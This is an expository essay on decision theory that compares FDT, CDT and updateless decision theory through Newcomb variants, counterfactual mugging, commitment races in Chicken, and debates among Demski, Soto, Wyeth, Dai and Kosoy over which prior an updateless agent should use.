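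Schwarz also argues that you can get many of FDT's benefits by changing what an agent wants. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Similarly, a CDT agent that took enough pride in honouring bets it would have accepted would pay Omega.

FDT agents can also lose money because of how they would act in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz illustrates this with Newcomb's Revenge, in which you can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem, and nothing if it expects that you would take one. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, while people committed to taking both get $1,001,000.

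A 2026 reply, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, points out that an FDT agent that knows about the demon will take both boxes in the original problem too, and collect $1,001,000. It loses only if its simulated self wrongly believes that it faces the original problem. If we allow such deception, we can also invent Newcomb's Apology, where the predictor rewards people who would take one box in the original:

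| What you would do in Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb's Revenge | Newcomb's Apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology are equally likely, they cancel out, and taking one box comes out ahead because it does better in the original problem. The reply is therefore to compare theories only on fair problems, in which the predictor responds to what you do rather than to your theory, and in which you know which problems you might be facing.

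A commenter objected that the simulated agent could give different answers in Newcomb's problem and Revenge only if it knew which one the real agent faced, and that it could then work out that it was a simulation. The author replied that FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on which other problems are possible and how much weight each gets. If Newcomb's problem and Revenge were the only possibilities and the predictors were perfect, taking one box would be better as long as the probability of Revenge was below about 49.97%.

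So it matters how common such demons are. A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy but hardly ever reward a disposition to take both boxes. That seems right about ordinary life. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other, so everyday cases of trust may not be Newcomb problems.

The two sides also disagree about what is fair. Schwarz notes that defenders of CDT can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends on the contents of a box that the agent does not control. Bentham's Bulldog adds that FDT, CDT and EDT each do best by their own measure of utility, so a theory proves nothing by winning on its own measure.

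### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks we can keep FDT's appeal by judging acts and dispositions separately, each by the expected utility it causes. On this view, which MacAskill calls Global CDT, betraying your partner in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act, even though you should be the sort of person who cooperates. In counterfactual mugging, it implies that you should become disposed to pay before the toss, but that refusing is the right act once you have lost. If you pay, a disposition that it was rational to acquire has led you to act irrationally.

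Bentham's Bulldog draws the same distinction and argues that the case for FDT ignores it. When someone rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will of course do better.

Demski answered that the distinction clarifies the argument for FDT but doesn't block it, because the best procedures should follow the best policies, and the best policies should take the best acts. MacAskill is willing to judge anything by its expected utility, including an algorithm's output for a given input. If the predictor runs your algorithm, the best output in Bomb is Left. Global CDT therefore recommends Left as an output and Right as an act. MacAskill would presumably tell you to choose Right because of Guaranteed Payoffs, but Demski rejects that principle.

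Under global CDT, someone who first hears of the game after losing also has no reason to pay, since a disposition to pay can then only cost them $100.

FDT's critics also object that it often gives no definite advice, because it doesn't settle which processes run your algorithm. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Whether it runs the same algorithm as ours depends on what the sign means there, and MacAskill doubts that there is any deeper fact. FDT also requires working out what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, but Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, including that the opaque box contains a round square. The proposal in the July 2026 defence is meant to avoid both problems. The agent acts on a link between two processes only when it can find and exploit a mapping between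 them, and otherwise follows CDT. Even if this fails, you can still be updateless by scoring policies with ordinary conditional probabilities from your prior. Bentham's Bulldog describes a theory of this kind, updateless EDT, which recommends whatever act you would have expected at the start of time to give you the most utility. Its followers would pay Omega without having to decide what counts as the same algorithm.

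## Which prior should an updateless agent use, and what does it lose by not updating?

Demski's reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* showed that an updateless agent can still choose its sandwich by taste. The prior determines only how much each situation counts. These weights don't affect the choice of sandwich, but they do affect the choice in counterfactual mugging, and they may come from beliefs the agent no longer holds.

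### Paying for a hypothesis you have given up

Suppose Omega uses a question of fact instead of a coin. It asks you for $100 and explains that, if there had been canals on Mars, it would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on learning there were none. You know there are none. But when you were ten you gave the canals probability q, and your prior dates from then:

Paying: q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100

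Refusing: $0

Paying is better once q is above 1/101, or about 1%. If you gave the canals a 5% probability, paying has an expected value of $405, so under UDT you should hand over the money because of a belief you have since dropped for good reasons. This is harder to accept than paying after a coin toss, because one half was the right probability for the coin before it landed, while 5% for the canals may just have reflected a child's ignorance.

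A UDT agent acts on its prior, but a person has had many states of belief, and the theory doesn't specify which one is the prior. Cole Wyeth discussed this with updateless decision theorists for a week before writing *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), and found no agreement among them. On what Wyeth takes to be the strongest view, and perhaps the original one, the prior should come from as early as possible, even from before the agent existed, in case someone predicted its behavior when deciding whether to create it. A prior that early contains only what pure reasoning can supply about the actual world. Wyeth thinks going back that far would greatly magnify any fault in the prior. An updating agent with a reasonable prior will usually correct its mistakes as evidence comes in, whereas an updateless one may keep acting on them.

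In *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* (2025), Wyeth advises anyone who wants to adopt UDT to use a fairly recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment. They will then pay for future coin tosses but never for the canals. But if they adopt UDT after losing the toss, they have no reason to pay Nesov's Omega either. They would pay if they used a prior from a minute before the toss and refuse if they used one from a minute after, so the original dispute about whether to pay becomes a dispute about which date's prior to use.

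Wyeth is mainly concerned with people who build AI agents. If they gave an agent a very early prior, it would give up some value for the sake of worlds that its designers already know are not theirs, which Wyeth calls a tax. Wyeth thinks agents should keep updating at least until they know more than we do.

An early prior may not favor paying either. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the lizards offer more than Omega does, a UDT agent with this prior will refuse Omega on Earth, even though it can see that it isn't in Lizard World. The lizards resemble the rival predictor who pays people for refusing. Demski argues more generally that an agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in,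 and that a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. The usual claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes that none of these worlds interferes with the incentive to pay.

A commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* asked whether this problem was specific to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might be confident that God rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The commenter suggested that a reasonable prior might solve both problems. It's true that an odd prior can trouble either agent when the evidence can't rule out the odd hypothesis, but the UDT agent also has to please lizards that it has ruled out.

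Demski also imagines Omega coming back every week, forever, to ask for another $100 on the same coin toss. If you had won, Omega would have brought you $10,000 every week. The stakes are the same each time, so UDT says to keep paying. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people who happily paid once would feel like fools. One possible remedy is a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, which lets an agent lag behind its evidence but requires it to take every fact into account eventually. Such an agent could pay for a while and then stop, and could still pay whenever Omega tosses a new coin. The condition doesn't say how long the lag should be, and an agent with no lag would be an updating agent. Demski uses the condition to show the conflict between UDT and learning, but doesn't fully endorse it.

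### When the coin is a digit of pi

Omega can also stake the money on a mathematical fact, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. It could ask you for a random number before you know that the number will determine which digit it uses, to show that it hasn't picked one to suit itself. Until you work out the digit, you give each answer a probability of one half, and being someone who pays is worth $4,950 as before. Logical updatelessness means using those same probabilities to decide whether to pay, even after you have calculated the digit.

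Martín Soto finds a fundamental trade-off here between the benefits of acting on the digit and the benefits of not acting on it, and the same trade-off arises for every other fact you might learn. Knowing more mathematics helps you in many situations, often ones you can't foresee, and standard theorems about the value of information show that using what you learn often serves your goals. But if you let the digit guide all your choices, the version of you that finds it odd and the version that would have found it even will each look after its own outcome, and you lose the advantage of being someone who pays.

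Soto explains why you can't just learn everything and then decide what to use. If that decision rests on everything you have learned, it rests partly on the fact that you lost, and you will decide to use that fact and keep your $100. If it rests only on your old prior, you are being updateless again. You could avoid this problem if you knew in advance every use the digit would have. For example, if it could only ever help you answer a question on a quiz show, you could resolve to use it there and ignore it everywhere else. But nobody can list beforehand all the situations they will meet.

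Wyeth worries that an updateless agent might follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. Suppose your prior dates from when you were learning to multiply, and gives a 5% chance that 17 × 23 is 401. The answer is 391. If Omega asks for $100 because it would have given you $10,000 had the answer been 401, paying has an expected value of $405 under that prior. You could face a similar demand for every wrong answer you once took seriously. But you can't ignore all the results of calculation, because you need arithmetic to compare policies. Demski has remarked that paying seems compelling when the bet is on a digit very far along in pi, and less so when it is on one near the start. That matches most people's intuitions, but it doesn't settle how much mathematics the prior should include.

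### Commitment races

Soto accepts that Omega's game is an odd one that we will almost certainly never play. But bargaining often has the same structure, and Soto illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gets 1, a driver who swerves gets 0, and both get −10 if they crash. You can commit yourself to keep going before you know what the other driver will do. If p is the probability that they will then back down:

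Committing: p × 1 − (1 − p) × 10 = 11p − 10

Yielding: 0

Committing is better when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. If both drivers are that confident, both commit and crash, even though each has followed the best policy by its own prior.

Finding out more about the other driver before deciding can hurt you. If you learn that the other driver has committed to driving straight, your best response is to swerve, and a driver who expects you to respond that way has a reason to commit. Even thinking hard about what the other driver will do might tell you something you would rather not have known. Both drivers are therefore under pressure to commit early, on the basis of vague first impressions. Demski has described two updateless agents in this position as racing to make the least informed decision.

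The crash requires both drivers to be very confident, and Soto grants that it is unclear how common such priors are. Most thinking may well be safe, and most agents may realize that it is before they do anything drastic. The worry is about agents that notice the race while they still have strange beliefs about everything else.

Soto doubts that superintelligent AI systems would avoid conflicts of this kind simply by being updateless, as some people expect. Most such systems would have to settle on the same high degree of updatelessness. To trade with agents they can never contact, they would have to reason from roughly the same state of ignorance. When they did meet, they would have to find bargains that leave no mutual gains unclaimed, without falling into commitment races. Soto says that none of this looks very likely (above 80%) and personally thinks it unlikely (below 50%). These figures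 are judgments, and Soto later said that successful bargaining between agents who meet might be among the likelier items. Natural selection among agents doesn't settle the matter either, because agents that stake everything on their prior may ruin themselves, while those that always adapt to others may lose their resources to bullies.

### Attempts to escape the trade-off

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that updateless agents don't refuse to learn or fear information. They learn by reacting to news as their past selves would have wanted, so they never need to stay ignorant unless someone perversely punishes them for knowing things. Soto agreed, and admitted that calling such agents scared of information was something of a caricature. The trade-off is over whether an agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this in advance using its prior, and agents with different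 priors may make choices that clash. Soto also doesn't think that more intelligence is sure to help. Getting smarter makes it easier to beat a human at Go but not to beat a copy of yourself, and bargaining with equally clever agents may be more like playing the copy.

Another commenter argued that learning about a bully's commitment needn't force you to give in. You could offer to take turns at winning, which gives each driver 0.5 on average, and keep going often enough that refusing the offer has a lower expected payoff. If you keep going with probability x, a committed driver expects 1 − 11x, which is less than 0.5 once x is above about 4.5%. At that rate, you lose only about 0.45 on average by standing up to the bully. This seems a sensible way to treat bullies, but it prevents the crash only if they foresee your response and care about it. Soto pointed out that the other driver might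 disagree about what is fair and might punish you for insisting on your view.

A simpler proposal is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it can work out a commitment's consequences before making it. It still pays Omega after an ordinary coin toss, but refuses when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin. The proposer was willing to accept this refusal because such muggings should be rare.

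Soto objected that there is no sharp line between calculating and observing. If you read the digit off a calculator's screen, it is hard to say which you have done. Soto was more worried that other agents might keep the advantages of ignoring mathematics and commit early to exploiting agents that had given them up. The proposer didn't see why the existence of such agents was a problem, and accepted that the theory would lose some value. I think this compromise is the most attractive one for the mugging itself, but it doesn't help with the Martian canals, because you found out about those by observation and the agent would still pay.

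In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin let an agent change its prior when it comes across a possibility it had never thought of. The agent asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the possibility. Then, among the policies it can still carry out, it follows the one that is best by that prior. Their example is also a game of Chicken. Alice plays against a driver who predicts her policy and responds to it, so she plans to keep going, expecting the other driver to swerve. But the other driver keeps going, and it then occurs to her for the first time that some drivers are reckless and never swerve.

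With the payoffs above, if Alice decides she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 20%, keeping going is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so she swerves. But an ordinary driver who foresees this can keep going just to make her think of reckless drivers. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot always follow the policy that is best by its revised prior and also be safe from this sort of exploitation. They would rather accept the exploitation than have Alice ignore a possibility she now takes seriously.

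Soto answers that open-mindedness leaves the trade-off in place and only explores which partial commitments look good by our present prior. A defender replied that if we know of specific reasons staying open-minded would hurt us, stopping can be the right choice under the theory itself, and that if we know of none, it seems arbitrary to assume it would hurt us.

Demski would go further and let an agent revise its prior as it learns which prior it ought to endorse. An AI system might be meant to use humanity's prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates. Giving each a weight of one half might lead to disaster as judged by the correct one, so the system should find out which is correct and use that. People are in a similar position, because we don't know exactly what our own priors are. This version could deal with the canals, because you could decide that your younger self should never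 have given them 5% while still thinking that one half was right for the coin. But you would need a standard for good priors that isn't just accuracy, since the most accurate prior would have assigned probability 1 to your losing the toss. Demski accepts that we need such a standard but doesn't supply one.

An imaginary critic in Demski's essay objects that an agent which updates at all will want to rewrite itself to be more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged either. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which builds on their work, their theorem shows that an agent using the original UDT has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided it has a coherent prior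 and is logically omniscient. A logically omniscient agent already knows every digit of pi, so the theorem doesn't settle whether to be logically updateless. The follow-up replaces omniscience with a condition on how the agent learns mathematics, and allows errors that shrink to zero on average over time. Neither result helps someone choose a prior. Demski still thinks that people who see no appeal in UDT are missing something, but writes in *Coherent Care* that the aim is not to defend it as the perfect decision theory.

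### Dai's list of puzzles

By 2023 Wei Dai was unsure whether UDT was on the right track. Besides indexical values, Dai's list of open problems that year included commitment races and the lack of a workable form of logical updatelessness. UDT treats disagreements about how to reason from the fact of your own existence as differences in preference, and Dai asked whether that was right and where such preferences would come from. UDT also assumes that an agent can inspect its own source code to find which other decisions are linked to its own, which humans can't do. Dai added that game theory gets more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents, and that nobody had settled how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical fact were different.

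Another puzzle concerns a group of two UDT agents and one CDT agent. Someone pairs them at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, and nobody knows who the CDT agent is. Suppose that a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, while two cooperators get 3 each and two betrayers get 1 each. A UDT agent is equally likely to meet the other UDT agent, who will choose as it does, or the CDT agent, who will betray it:

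UDT agent, cooperating: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5

UDT agent, betraying: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

CDT agent, betraying: 5

The UDT agents therefore cooperate and average 1.5, while the CDT agent always meets a cooperator and gets 5. If the CDT agent switched to UDT, all three would cooperate and it would get only 3, so it has no reason to switch. This undermines the argument that UDT must be an improvement because agents with other theories would want to switch to it.

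One reply to Dai was that an agent always benefits when others believe its choices are linked to theirs and it knows they are not, much as a cheater benefits when he can't be caught. The example supports this reply, because the UDT agents would betray the CDT agent if they could recognise it, and it would then get 1 while they averaged 2. So the example shows that whether an agent would want to adopt UDT depends on which other agents are present and what they know, not that the UDT agents choose badly.

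Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, replied that these problems were no longer wide open. In Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, an agent can represent its uncertainty as a set of probability distributions, and it judges a policy by the worst of them. In an unfinished extension that Kosoy calls haggling, agents start by demanding the best result they can hope for and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what its members demand. Three identical hagglers would all cooperate in Dai's game. If one lowered its demands more slowly, the other two might cooperate while it betrayed them, so a CDT agent could become a stubborn haggler and be no worse off. But if all three lowered their demands at very different rates, they might all betray one another.

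Kosoy concluded that progress in this field supports the intuition behind UDT and many of its recommendations, but not any of the old attempts to formalise it. Kosoy also withdrew an earlier claim that haggling always leads to efficient results, and acknowledged an unsolved problem in the version of infra-Bayesianism meant to handle copies and indexical values. One possible solution would be to accept that experiences worse than death don't matter, which Kosoy strongly dislikes.

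Some of this work has now been implemented. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that scores each policy by its worst-case expected reward, follows the highest-scoring one, updates its beliefs on what it observes, and rescores the policies. The score can depend on the policy itself, which is necessary when a predictor is involved. So an agent can choose between whole policies and still learn from its observations, but this procedure doesn't address what the agent should do about the results of its own calculations.

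Kosoy did not persuade Dai. In Dai's experience, an approach to a philosophical problem can look very close to success and then run into new difficulties. Kosoy's approach was also still at an early stage. Dai wanted to know how a haggler should choose its prior, and said that "it's subjective" would be an unsatisfying answer. Kosoy replied that the prior is indeed subjective, because no prior does best in every possible world, and asked what was missing from that answer.
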